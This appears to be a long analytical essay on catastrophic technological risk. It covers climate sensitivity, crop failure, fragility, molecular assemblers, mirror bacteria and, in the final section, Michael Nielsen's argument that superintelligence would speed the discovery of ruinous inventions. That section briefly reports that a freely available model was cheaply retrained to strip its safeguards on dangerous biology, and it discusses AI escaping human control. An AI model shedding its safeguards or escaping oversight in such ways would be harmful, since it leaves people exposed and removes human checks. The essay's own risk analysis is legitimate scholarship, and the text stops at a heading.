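In Bostrom's counterfactual, a more sensitive climate warms by 15°C or 20°C instead of about 3°C. He notes that the problem would also have been worse if fossil fuels had been more abundant and cheaper to extract, or if clean energy had been more expensive and harder to develop. The climate could also have responded late, with little visible harm while the gases built up and then a sudden jump in temperature. In all these cases, people would have had the same engines and motives.

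Long-term warming is now about 1.4°C, according to Carrier Management (2026), far below the 15°C in Bostrom's scenario. At UNEP's rate of 0.1°C for every five years of emissions at current levels, it would take about 680 years to reach 15°C. This crude extrapolation ignores feedbacks, but it shows that emissions alone would not produce Bostrom's scenario this century.

Bostrom also doubts that human civilization could have arisen in such a sensitive climate. In the Cambrian period, about 500 million years ago, carbon dioxide levels were around 4,000 parts per million, a little over three doublings from the level of about 410 when he was writing. At the usual best estimate of 3°C per doubling, that difference would add about 10°C of warmth, other things being equal. At five times that sensitivity, it would add nearly 50°C, which complex life would probably not have survived, although the sun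 was slightly fainter then.

He therefore suggests a different counterfactual, with a gas so rare in nature that the Earth's past would contain no evidence about its effects. Chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, are very strong greenhouse gases and also damage the ozone layer. Governments phased them out under the Montreal Protocol. If industry had depended on them much more, and the warming had appeared only after a long delay, an agreement might have come too late.

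Bostrom thinks that for warming to threaten civilization, we may also have to assume that people could not cool the planet artificially. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere might cool it, but *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) warns of a "termination shock", in which a war or some other disruption stops the spraying and the suppressed warming returns abruptly. Spraying might therefore improve the most likely outcome but make the worst one worse.

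### Whether climate change is an existential risk

UNEP's latest Emissions Gap Report projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries fully carry out their pledges, as Al-Monitor reported in *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) also projected 2.8°C under current policies, down from 3.1°C the year before. UNEP expects warming to peak at 1.7°C to 1.8°C even with strict action from now on, and no longer thinks warming can be kept to 1.5°C without a substantial overshoot.

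The worst outcomes of climate change are much less likely than central projections like these and much more harmful, so the central projections alone cannot show whether climate change could be an existential risk. Kemp and colleagues argue that scientists have neglected these worst outcomes. They give an 18 per cent chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 4.5°C, well above the best estimate of 3°C. Thawing permafrost and burning forests could release greenhouse gases on top of those that people emit. In one set of simulations, low cloud decks over the oceans broke up at carbon dioxide levels that the world might approach by the end of the century, adding about 8°C of warming. Kemp and colleagues describe effects of this kind as largely speculative.

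The 2022 paper "Climate Endgame" gives four reasons to worry that climate change could cause a global catastrophe. Changes in climate played a part in the collapse or transformation of earlier societies and in all five of the great mass extinctions. Climate change could also set off other disasters, such as wars and epidemics. It could strain food, water and financial systems until they failed together. It could also stop humanity from recovering from another catastrophe, such as a nuclear war that people would have survived in a stable climate.

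The historical evidence is hard to apply to modern societies. Ancient societies could not ship grain across an ocean, and Kemp and colleagues advise care in drawing lessons from premodern cases. Mass extinctions show what carbon can do to life in general, but most of the species that died out could not move crops, build sea walls or cool a room. The argument about recovery is harder to dismiss. On that argument, warming could contribute to human extinction even if it could never cause it alone, which makes climate change a risk factor in Ord's sense.

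Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied in the same journal that people should neither understate nor overstate catastrophic climate risks. They objected that climate researchers had already relied heavily on extreme emissions scenarios that were becoming implausible. Kemp and colleagues answered that catastrophic risks were still neglected and plausible enough to study. Both sides have some support. *Climate Endgame* notes that the highest standard emissions scenario had matched total emissions until then better than the others, but it also accepts that cheaper renewable energy could change this. UNEP's projections since then suggest that it has, although lower emissions do not remove the uncertainty about how the climate will respond.

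*Climate Endgame* proposes research and gives no probability of extinction. It also avoids the usual definition of existential risk, which Kemp and colleagues find "deeply ambiguous" because it depends on what people value in the long term. They use the term global catastrophe for a loss of 25 per cent of the world's people together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. Their evidence supports the view that climate change could contribute to such a loss. It gives much less support to the claim that burning fossil fuels will cause an existential catastrophe by itself, although that claim is not absurd, because very high warming is possible.

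### Crop failure as an example

How many people a given amount of warming kills depends on how they live. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper first published in 2018, borrow an approach from disaster studies that makes this explicit. They write existential risk as a product:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the harmful event, such as a drought. Vulnerability is a weakness in human systems that lets the event do damage, and exposure is the extent to which people and systems are in its path. The formula has no units, so it can't be used to calculate a probability of extinction, but it shows that people can lower a risk by reducing any of the three factors. Kemp and colleagues add a fourth, response, because governments may react to a disaster in ways that make it worse.

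Simultaneous crop failure is a good example. Kemp and colleagues cite an estimate that the chance of the top four maize-producing regions all suffering production losses of more than 10 per cent in the same year is 7 per cent with 2°C of warming and 86 per cent with 4°C. If each year is independent of the last, the probability of two such years in a row is about 0.5 per cent at 2°C and 74 per cent at 4°C. Consecutive failures matter because a country with a year's reserve of grain can get through one bad harvest much more easily than two.

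That estimate describes the hazard, but the number of people who go hungry depends on what governments and traders do next. Imagine a group of exporting countries that normally grows 100 units of maize, eats 60 and sells 40 abroad. A drought reduces the harvest to 90. If everyone cuts consumption by the same proportion, the importers get 36 units, which is 10 per cent less than usual. If the exporters keep eating 60, the importers get 30, which is 25 per cent less. If frightened governments ban exports, the importers get nothing.

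Exposure in this example depends on how many people eat food from the affected regions, or animals fed on it, so it can be high even far from any drought. Vulnerability depends on whether countries have reserves, whether poor families can pay higher prices, and whether people can switch to other crops. The same distinction applies to heat. Kemp and colleagues cite a finding by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that 50 to 75 per cent of the world's population could face life-threatening heat and humidity by 2100. Many of those people would survive if they had cool rooms and reliable electricity.

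Liu and colleagues also sort vulnerabilities and exposures by origin, which helps show who could change them. Some come from the human condition, such as the need to eat every day, and these are the only ones that ordinary policy can't change. Some exist because nobody acted, as when a government never builds a grain reserve. Others result from mistaken action, such as a subsidy that leads farmers to plant the same crop everywhere. People create a few on purpose, as an army does when it cuts off a city's food.

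Avin, Wintle and colleagues proposed a related classification in 2018, in a paper that appears in *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024). They ask which critical system a threat would break, how the damage would spread globally, and why people would fail to prevent or limit it. In the maize example, the critical system is the food supply, the damage spreads through trade and prices, and prevention fails because exporters have no binding agreement to keep selling. An equally bad harvest after a volcanic eruption would be classified almost the same way. A grain reserve would help in both cases, but a ban on coal would not help with the harvest lost to the eruption.

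A 10 per cent loss of maize would still fall far short of causing the 1.2 billion deaths in Bostrom's threshold for devastation. Farmers feed much of the crop to animals, and people could eat some of that grain instead. A bad harvest would become a global catastrophe only if several things went wrong together, such as repeated failures of other staple crops, export bans and war. Liu and colleagues consider slow combinations of this kind potentially more likely than a single event that kills everyone, but they do not estimate the probability of either.

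### The fragile world hypothesis

A society can become more fragile even if nobody invents a weapon. A severe solar storm would have done little damage in 1800, before power grids existed, but one today could cut off electricity to hospitals, water pumps and food stores over a large area. *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (Manheim 2020) discusses how a certain type of complexity can make a civilization fragile in this way. According to *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises*, the hypothesis is that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will increase until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

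"Almost certain" is a weak claim if the period has no end. A constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year also makes collapse almost certain eventually, and the cumulative risk reaches 63 per cent within a thousand years without any increase in fragility. To be informative, the hypothesis has to mean that the risk in each century will rise, or at least will not fall fast enough to keep the total low. If the risk were 1 per cent in the first century and halved every century after that, the total would stay below 2 per cent however long the period.

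It is hard to judge whether fragility is rising, because the connections that spread a failure also help people survive one. International trade lets a country with a failed harvest buy food from a country with a good one, and deaths from famine have fallen sharply since the 1960s. But trade also makes many countries depend on a few large exporters. Kemp and colleagues warn that networks are fragile when their parts are very similar and a few dominant ones connect to all the others. Such a network may handle many small shocks well and then fail badly in a large one, so a long record of handling small shocks is poor evidence that it would handle a large one.

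In Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, technology gives people the means to devastate civilization, and political conditions let it happen. In a fragile world, the shock may instead come from nature or an ordinary mistake, so civilization could collapse even under a world government with perfect policing. Remedies for fragility would include spare capacity, local supplies of essential goods, and simpler systems that people can repair.

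Both accounts hold that a technology's danger depends on the kind of world it exists in. Bostrom makes it depend on the semi-anarchic default condition. Liu and colleagues go further and include every weakness that might turn an event into a disaster. On their view, the same engine may be dangerous in one country and fairly safe in another. At 15°C or 20°C of warming, though, almost any society would be vulnerable, because no plausible grain reserve would save the world's agriculture. The broader view also makes it easy to call nearly any social problem an existential risk, since most problems weaken some system that people might one day need.

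In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues combine research on how complex systems produce risks with research on the worst outcomes. They argue that much of the risk of global catastrophe comes from hazards and vulnerabilities that arise within the global system and then interact. *What could go wrong?* describes a 2023 report in which the UN's disaster-risk office takes a similar approach, looking for hazards that could escalate when they meet particular vulnerabilities and exposures.

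Fossil fuels cause the warming that threatens harvests, and they also power the ships, tractors and fertiliser plants on which the food supply depends, so the factors in the formula are not independent. If a technology raises both the hazard and the vulnerability by half, their product rises by 125 per cent. But the wealth from fossil fuels also paid for irrigation, hospitals and air conditioning, which reduce vulnerability. A technology that doubles a hazard and halves people's vulnerability to it leaves the product unchanged. The benefits and the damage also arrive at different times and in different places. A family in a rich country may have enjoyed the wealth for a century, while the heat harms people who burned very little of the fuel and have far fewer means to protect themselves.

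## Nanotechnology and mirror life: giving up a technology or one branch of it

By the time scientists understood what fossil fuels were doing to the climate, billions of people depended on them. A technology that nobody has built yet should be easier to give up, since nobody relies on it. Writers on the subject use the word relinquishment for a decision not to develop a technology, or one branch of it. But people have to make that decision without being able to examine what they are giving up. In 2000 a prominent computer engineer called for limits on several entire fields of research, and the research went on. In 2024 a group of scientists asked their colleagues not to create one kind of organism, and as far as anyone knows nobody is now trying to.

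### Drexler's assembler

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described a machine called an assembler, which would be too small to see. It would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bonded where its instructions required. Drexler took living cells, which build proteins by following genetic instructions, as evidence that molecular machines could manufacture things. His assemblers would work with a far wider range of materials than cells do.

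An assembler could in principle make almost anything chemically stable for which someone had a design, while most factories make only a few kinds of product. Assemblers would have been a general-purpose technology because nearly every industry makes or uses physical goods, and because they could also have built better assemblers and the instruments for further inventions.

Even placing a million atoms a second, one assembler would need far longer than the age of the universe to make a chair. Drexler therefore proposed having assemblers build more assemblers. He imagined one that copied itself in 1,000 seconds, with each copy then doing the same. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be about 69 billion of them.

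If a replicator could feed on ordinary matter outdoors, its numbers would keep doubling until it ran short of material or energy. Drexler himself warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People in the field called this the grey goo problem. The ability to self-replicate would have made assemblers useful, but it also seemed to make them dangerous, as von Neumann would have expected.

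### Joy's case for relinquishment

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had enjoyed Drexler's book in the 1980s. Physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. In the summer of 1999 one of them, Brosl Hasslacher, told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical. Joy reread Drexler, was alarmed, and wrote the essay *Why the future doesn't need us* for *Wired* (Joy, 2000).

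Joy worried first that nanotechnology, genetic engineering and robotics would all produce things that could copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also thought these technologies would be much easier to obtain than older weapons. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons had usually required large programmes. With the new technologies, knowledge alone might be enough, so a small group could cause destruction that had once taken a state. Bostrom later called this a Type 1 vulnerability.

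Commercial pressure added to the danger, because companies were developing the new technologies for profit, whereas governments had developed nuclear weapons in secret laboratories. Joy accepted that the benefits could be enormous, and he cited a later book that Drexler co-wrote, which suggested that assemblers could make any product for no more than the cost of wood. But he expected destructive uses of nanotechnology to be easier to create than constructive ones, and he thought a laboratory accident might be enough to release grey goo.

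Joy then looked for an alternative to stopping. Moving into space would leave most people behind, and the emigrants might take the problem with them. Drexler had proposed a shield of nanomachines that would act as an immune system for the biosphere and destroy escaped replicators. Joy replied that the shield might attack the biosphere, as immune systems sometimes attack the body. He expected defences against engineered organisms and robots to have similar problems, and doubted that they would be ready in time. He was left with relinquishment, by which he meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

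The essay is weakest in comparing the two remedies. Joy rejected shields because they could fail or backfire, but he was more forgiving about relinquishment, which could also fail. He wrote that relinquishment is harder to verify when forbidden work is harder to tell from legitimate work, and that the new technologies do not divide clearly into military and commercial uses. Together, these statements imply that inspectors would have a very hard job. He hoped that greater openness, a code of ethics for scientists and the courage of whistleblowers would make up for this.

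His main precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. Conventions against biological weapons followed in 1972 and against chemical weapons in 1993. The example is encouraging, but the United States gave up only one use of a technology and kept microbiology, vaccines and its laboratories. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, which it could do partly because the permitted and forbidden work looked alike.

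Several technologists replied to Joy within months. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, argued that the developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) called relinquishment unrealistic and accused Joy of ignoring people who had already studied the problem. Both replies were right that nobody was going to stop, but this prediction about politics does not make the technology any safer.

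### Whether assemblers could work

The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers were impossible. He pictured a machine that picked up atoms with tiny fingers. Because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, too few of them would fit around the site of a reaction, and the atoms they held would tend to stick to them.

Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes guide reactions without them, he said, and a machine could bring reactive molecules together mechanically. In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003, Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, so an enzyme-like machine could never make steel or silicon chips. Drexler said his machines would not need water or enzymes. Smalley had given good reasons to doubt one design, and Drexler had no working machine to show that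 a different one was possible. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such systems might become, and recommended experiments.

Meanwhile Drexler had changed his mind about replication. In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that useful molecular manufacturing would not need free-living replicators. The machinery could be fixed in place inside a factory and depend on instructions and special chemicals that people supplied. The factory could still build copies of itself. If a one-gram factory and its copies doubled in number 20 times, they would weigh about a tonne in total, but none of them could move around or consume plants for raw material.

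Phoenix and Drexler thought that grey goo would be very difficult to build and that people would have little reason to build it, but they still wanted governments to prohibit it. They were more worried about ordinary weapons, because states would have a strong motive to use cheap and rapid manufacturing in an arms race. Much of the danger would therefore have remained even if a ban on grey goo had worked perfectly. By the test of blocking the worst application, molecular manufacturing would have been dangerous as a general technology.

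As far as anyone knows, no laboratory has built a general-purpose assembler. Researchers can push single atoms around a surface with the tip of a microscope, and three chemists won the 2016 Nobel Prize for molecules that work as simple machines, but none of these devices can build whatever its owner wants. Most products sold as nanotechnology are very small particles, coatings and electronic parts. In 2000, Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years".

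He was wrong partly because he treated progress in one technique as evidence about another. Molecular electronics requires molecules that carry or switch a current, whereas an assembler would have to place molecules accurately, billions of times, in a programmable order. A broad ban based on this confusion could have blocked useful technologies that have nothing to do with assemblers. For example, several Covid-19 vaccines use a form of nanotechnology called lipid nanoparticles, tiny droplets of fat that carry genetic instructions into cells.

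The worry may have been reasonable even though the forecast failed, because people could judge the risk only on what they knew at the time. But in 2000 even the experts disagreed about whether assemblers would work, and within four years Drexler, who had proposed them, decided that self-replication, their most notorious feature, was unnecessary. With that much uncertainty, a narrow commitment makes more sense than a broad one. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had started, published guidelines in 2000 against replicators that could copy themselves in a natural environment. Following this rule gives up nothing if assemblers are impossible, and very little if they are possible, because a factory could do the same work.

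### Stopping everything or stopping one thing

Bostrom makes a similar distinction and considers general relinquishment hopeless. He defines technology so broadly that stopping all of it would mean ending almost all inventive activity everywhere. If governments managed to do this, the result would be what he calls permanent stagnation, which he counts as an existential catastrophe. Joy's proposal was less extreme, but his three fields included much of the medicine and industry that people hoped to develop.

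Bostrom's example of giving up one branch of a technology, rather than the whole technology, is laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium with lasers. A method that used less energy or a smaller plant would weaken the main obstacle to making a bomb, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for that. He thinks the world would probably be better off if enrichment became harder and more expensive. He also argues that delaying a dangerous invention can help even if someone will eventually develop it, because defences might be developed first.

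Companies have continued to develop laser enrichment despite the danger. One of them, Global Laser Enrichment, has applied for a licence to build a commercial plant in Kentucky. The technique is easy to identify and few organisations could build it, but development has continued because power companies want cheaper fuel and governments want a secure supply.

### The pause in genetic engineering

Biologists had already tried pausing part of a technology instead of relinquishing all of it. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some feared that a harmless gut bacterium might acquire a dangerous gene and spread. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new toxin genes or DNA from animal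 viruses. Other work with recombinant DNA could continue.

In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to resume experiments with recombinant DNA. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and researchers would continue to put off the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. By the early 1980s diabetics were using insulin made by engineered bacteria.

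The pause held partly because few laboratories had the technique and most depended on public money. It was also short, so nobody had to give up a career. But the danger turned out to be smaller than the scientists had feared, so Asilomar is weak evidence that voluntary restraint would last if the danger were real. The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda while the Soviet programme was growing.

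### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right gloves. Life almost always uses only one form, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Nobody has made one, and it could only come from a laboratory, because evolution works in small steps and natural bacteria would have to reverse all the molecules together.

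Scientists had discussed the danger informally for decades, and Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, dates the first warning to 1992. But nobody assessed the danger thoroughly until 38 scientists from nine countries published a warning in *Science* in December 2024. *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, explains that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so the defences of people, animals and plants might fail against mirror bacteria, whose molecules are reversed. The viruses and other predators that keep natural bacteria in check might not attack them either. In the worst scenario the group could not rule out, mirror bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and kill a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

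The evidence for this is indirect. Experiments show that mirror proteins do not reliably provoke antibodies, for instance, but nobody can test a whole mirror bacterium without making one. Mirror bacteria might also compete poorly for food, because many natural nutrients would have the wrong handedness for them. Most of the authors were sceptical of the danger at first, and they invited others to find mistakes in their analysis. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) reports that the German Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the analysis in 2025 and supported its main findings.

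Adamala and colleagues recommended against creating mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They rejected the Asilomar solution because laboratories have accidents, and because even if scientists made a mirror bacterium that could not survive outdoors, someone else could remove the safeguards or repeat the work without them. Mirror antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some people and some fields, but nobody could deploy them across every ecosystem.

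The group included researchers who had seen creating mirror bacteria as a long-term goal. Ireland reports that the European Union, the United States and China had all funded projects on mirror life, some as recently as 2019. Nielsen writes in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that many of the scientists who had been pursuing basic elements of mirror life joined the warning and publicly abandoned that work. He considers mirror bacteria a plausible example of a "recipe for ruin", a cheap technology that could end humanity, although making them today would take considerable expertise and money.

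### What funders and governments have done

Funders acted first. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several in the United States said they would not pay for attempts to create mirror life, or that the synthetic biology they funded should avoid making it possible. UKRI, Britain's main public funder, was less restrictive. Its *Statement on research with potential misuse risk* lists work towards mirror organisms among research that needs careful management, but does not rule it out.

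International bodies have mostly issued advice. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) describes mirror life as a plausible cause of catastrophic harm with few foreseeable benefits. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* calls for international action, such as a dedicated global forum, to agree on red lines well before anyone can make a mirror organism. In 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association jointly declared that such organisms "should never be created". GCBR Organization Updates (2026) reports this statement and the British government's commitment to work on identifying and reducing the risks, including through international discussions.

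None of these measures is a binding international ban, and not every meeting has had prohibition as its goal. More than 125 people attended a workshop that Arizona State University and the University of Nevada, Reno, hosted in 2025. According to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), they discussed how safety rules and public dialogue could develop alongside the science, not whether the work should ever happen.

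There is still time to turn advice into law. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, puts the creation of mirror life 10 to 30 years away. Cuéllar and colleagues contrast mirror life with nuclear weapons, which the United States had already used when the United Nations began to discuss controlling them. When a Doomsday Clock announcement mentioned mirror life, James Smith of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund said that, unlike many of the other risks in the announcement, "this one is ahead of us" (quoted in AMR.Solutions, *The threat of mirror bacteria*, 2025).

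### Why this branch was separable

Unlike most dangerous research, mirror life research has an easily defined end product, an organism that copies itself using mirror molecules. Single mirror molecules cannot copy themselves, and they may make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. After a meeting of experts in January 2025, the UK government (2025) warned in a note that people sometimes call both kinds of research "mirror life", and that a ban on everything under that name could stop useful work on drugs and materials.

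It is less clear which earlier steps toward a mirror cell should be prohibited. Adamala and colleagues would also prohibit some precursors, such as a complete set of mirror genes, and consider monitoring sales of certain ingredients. Some scientists would stop the research at an earlier component. Other biologists are trying to build ordinary cells from non-living parts, and Ireland reports concern that their progress, combined with advances in mirror molecules, could one day help someone make a mirror cell. In *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, Tucholski (2026) points out that synthetic cells range from mixtures of chemicals that cannot reproduce to entities with their own genomes. Rules that apply only to certain categories of organism can miss systems in between, so she suggests judging a system by what it can do and where people will use it.

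*Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), published by the science-diplomacy foundation GESDA, reports that GESDA adviser Gérard Escher argued at a debate in Geneva for clear, narrow red lines instead of broad frameworks that try to anticipate every danger. Narrow red lines are easier to agree on and do less harm to other research. But if only the last step is forbidden, inspectors may have very little time to stop a laboratory that has completed all the others. Adamala and colleagues want several difficult and expensive steps to remain in the way of anyone who tries to make mirror life.

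Scientists also lose little by stopping. The main proposed use of mirror bacteria is to produce mirror molecules, which chemists can already make by other means. Governments would gain little from mirror bacteria either, and would risk a disease that might kill their own people and crops. By contrast, nuclear weapons gave states a military advantage, and laser enrichment promises cheaper fuel. Most ordinary motives for breaking a ban are therefore absent. A ban would not deter Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves, but they could not make mirror bacteria until the technology became much easier.

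The benefit of mirror bacteria could look larger later. If mirror drugs became important and the bacteria could make them far more cheaply than chemists, companies would have a reason to ask for an exception. Recombinant DNA would have failed this condition from the start, since engineered bacteria were themselves the useful product, and assemblers would have failed it too.

Very few laboratories could attempt a mirror bacterium now, and those that could would need a great deal of money, so a few large funders can prevent most attempts by refusing to pay for them. Cuéllar and colleagues warn that this works only if enough funders refuse, because a determined researcher could otherwise find one that had not. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects continued progress to make the work cheaper and simpler, and a wider range of people might then try it.

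A hypothetical calculation shows how quickly a voluntary ban could weaken as more laboratories become capable of breaking it. Suppose that each capable laboratory has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the ban in any year, independently of the others. With five such laboratories, the chance that at least one breaks it within ten years is about 40 per cent. With 50, it is more than 99 per cent. Real laboratories influence one another, and many would never consider breaking the ban, but their number would still matter a great deal. Cuéllar and colleagues therefore see codes of conduct and promises from funders as a first step towards regulation. They also warn that a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion, perhaps with help from AI, might produce a mirror bacterium sooner than the usual estimates suggest.

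## Artificial intelligence as a source of dangerous inventions

Mirror bacteria are out of reach for now because few people have the skill and money to make them. AI could change that, and it could also help people make other dangerous inventions, including some that governments cannot ban because nobody has thought of them yet. Nielsen based a general argument on this possibility in *ASI existential risk*, a talk he published in April 2025. He thinks superintelligence would be dangerous because of the power it conferred, whether humans or machines used that power. He believes the long debate about whether machines will escape human control has distracted people from this.

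In the talk, Nielsen assumes that superintelligence exists and can both reason and act in the physical world. He argues about what would follow if this happened and does not predict when it will.

### From understanding to ruin

Nielsen starts from the premise that a deep understanding of nature helps people do both good and harm. Quantum mechanics led to modern electronics and much of molecular biology, but it also helped physicists build nuclear weapons. They could not have discovered only the useful part of the theory. Von Neumann had made much the same argument about techniques, and Nielsen applies it to knowledge itself. The example is limited, though, because building a bomb required scarce material as well as knowledge.

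Nielsen argues that superintelligence would make this kind of understanding easy to obtain. Sceptics reply that AI only combines what scientists have already published. Nielsen answers that outstanding scientists spend much of their time doing the same, and that AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, outdid human experts after training on public data. Anyone who could build one superhuman mind could also run a million copies of it, each a thousand times faster. Nielsen worries that AI would increase "the supply of apocalyptic competence". Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 members by the mid-1990s, some of them with real scientific expertise, yet its attacks killed far fewer people than its leaders intended.

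Nielsen expects safeguards on single AI systems, such as training them to refuse dangerous requests, to fail as the technology spreads. In his main scenario, a member of a doomsday cult asks a superintelligent system to help start a catastrophic pandemic. A well-trained system would refuse, but armed forces and many open-source developers are unlikely to accept a system that withholds dangerous knowledge. He also thinks an unrestricted system will always be easier to build than a restricted one, because "understand reality as deeply as possible" is a clear goal, while people will always disagree about which truths a machine should withhold. Safeguards are also easy to remove. A group that included the biologist Kevin Esvelt needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain a freely available model so that it gave far more help with dangerous biology.

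Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, explained why controls on the largest developers might fail. Many rules assume that dangerous models need huge data centres, which governments can find. That assumption could become false as models get smaller and easier to hide, and as developers release more of them with open weights, which anyone can download and alter. Kembery cited a projection that the cost of training a model to a given level would fall about 1,000-fold in five years, so a $100 million model would cost $100,000. He warned that progress might level off. But in 2026 the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that open-weight models were only months behind the most capable closed ones. Their agreement with Nielsen on this point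 is more persuasive because they disagree with him about much else.

The argument also depends on at least one of Nielsen's "recipes for ruin" being possible. In the talk, these include inventions that would kill more than 90 per cent of people without ending humanity. He says nobody knows of one yet. If such recipes exist, superintelligence might find in a few years one that people would otherwise have taken centuries to find, or never found. Once many people had access to superintelligent systems, a refusal by the best-behaved systems to help would not protect anyone.

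### Why Nielsen rejects the word misuse

A cultist who asks an AI system for a weapon is misusing it in the ordinary sense. Nielsen accepts in a June 2025 postscript that his concern is in some sense about misuse. But he objects to treating misuse and rogue AI as separate problems, because what people do about one affects the other. The methods that make an AI system obey its developers would also help an army or a criminal group make its own system obey it.

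The word can also mislead readers into thinking that catching the few people who want to destroy the world would be enough. Nielsen thinks a great many people want to dominate others, and he points to colonial powers that destroyed indigenous societies, often out of indifference rather than malice. In a vulnerable world, such rivals might push one another towards ruinous weapons even if none of them wanted a catastrophe. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would call this a structural risk.

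Nielsen allows that machines might escape control, but argues that such a machine would be dangerous for the same reason as a human with the same abilities: "It is not control that fundamentally matters: it's the power conferred." He thinks the emphasis on rogue machines has led people who find them implausible to dismiss existential risk altogether.

Nielsen applies the same argument to human enhancement. Some people propose brain implants or genetic engineering so that humans can keep up with AI. He thinks this would probably make matters worse, because cleverer people could also find ruinous inventions. He agrees with a sceptic's objection that his real worry is scientific ingenuity rather than AI. AI matters in his argument because it would speed up discovery and give more people access to the results. In the terms used earlier, he considers AI dangerous by default.

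Treating the two problems as one has a drawback, however, because a government would still need to know which it was facing. Police, laws and checks by suppliers stop many human attackers but might do little against a superintelligent machine that was trying to avoid them.

### What faster discovery does to the risk

Suppose, for illustration, that each major scientific discovery independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of leading to a ruinous invention. The chance that at least one of *n* discoveries does so is 1 − 0.999^*n*, which is 9.5 per cent for 100 discoveries and 63 per cent for 1,000.

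If scientists make ten major discoveries a year, they take a century to make 1,000. If AI makes research ten times faster, they take a decade. The total risk from those 1,000 discoveries is the same either way, but with AI people face all of it within ten years. AI would add to the total risk only if it led to discoveries that people would otherwise not have made.

Faster discovery also leaves less time to build defences. Suppose scientists need five years to build a defence against a type of danger they have recognised. At ten discoveries a year, they make 50 more in the meantime, which carry a combined risk of 4.9 per cent. At 100 a year, they make 500, and the risk is 39 per cent. If AI also cut the time needed for the defence to six months, the risk would fall back to 4.9 per cent. The risk therefore depends on whether AI speeds up defences as much as discoveries, and defences often require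 factories, clinical trials and new laws as well as ideas.

None of this shows that recipes for ruin exist, and the figure of 0.1 per cent is made up. Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), call a risk speculative if nobody yet knows whether it is zero. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, although it was already either on course to hit or not. They use the term for AI that acts against its makers' intentions, but it also fits Nielsen's recipes.

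Uncertainty about whether ruinous inventions exist limits the total risk. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that none exist, and that otherwise each discovery has a 0.2 per cent chance of leading to one. The average risk from the first discovery is still 0.1 per cent, but the total risk from all discoveries can never exceed 50 per cent.

| Major discoveries | Risk if each has a 0.1 per cent chance | Risk if there is an even chance that no ruinous invention exists |
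|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 per cent | 9.1 per cent |
| 1,000 | 63 per cent | 43 per cent |
| 5,000 | 99 per cent | 50 per cent |

On the second assumption, people would also learn from surviving. After 1,000 harmless discoveries, the chance that ruinous inventions exist would fall from 50 to about 12 per cent. But people could get this evidence only by making discoveries that might have been ruinous.

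Nielsen compares the present debate to the one about global warming in the early twentieth century, when Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions from different simple models. Better models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s. He thinks the study of superintelligence still relies on simple models, and that these may be harder to improve because nobody can predict what something much cleverer than humans would do.

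### Whether slow adoption would protect people

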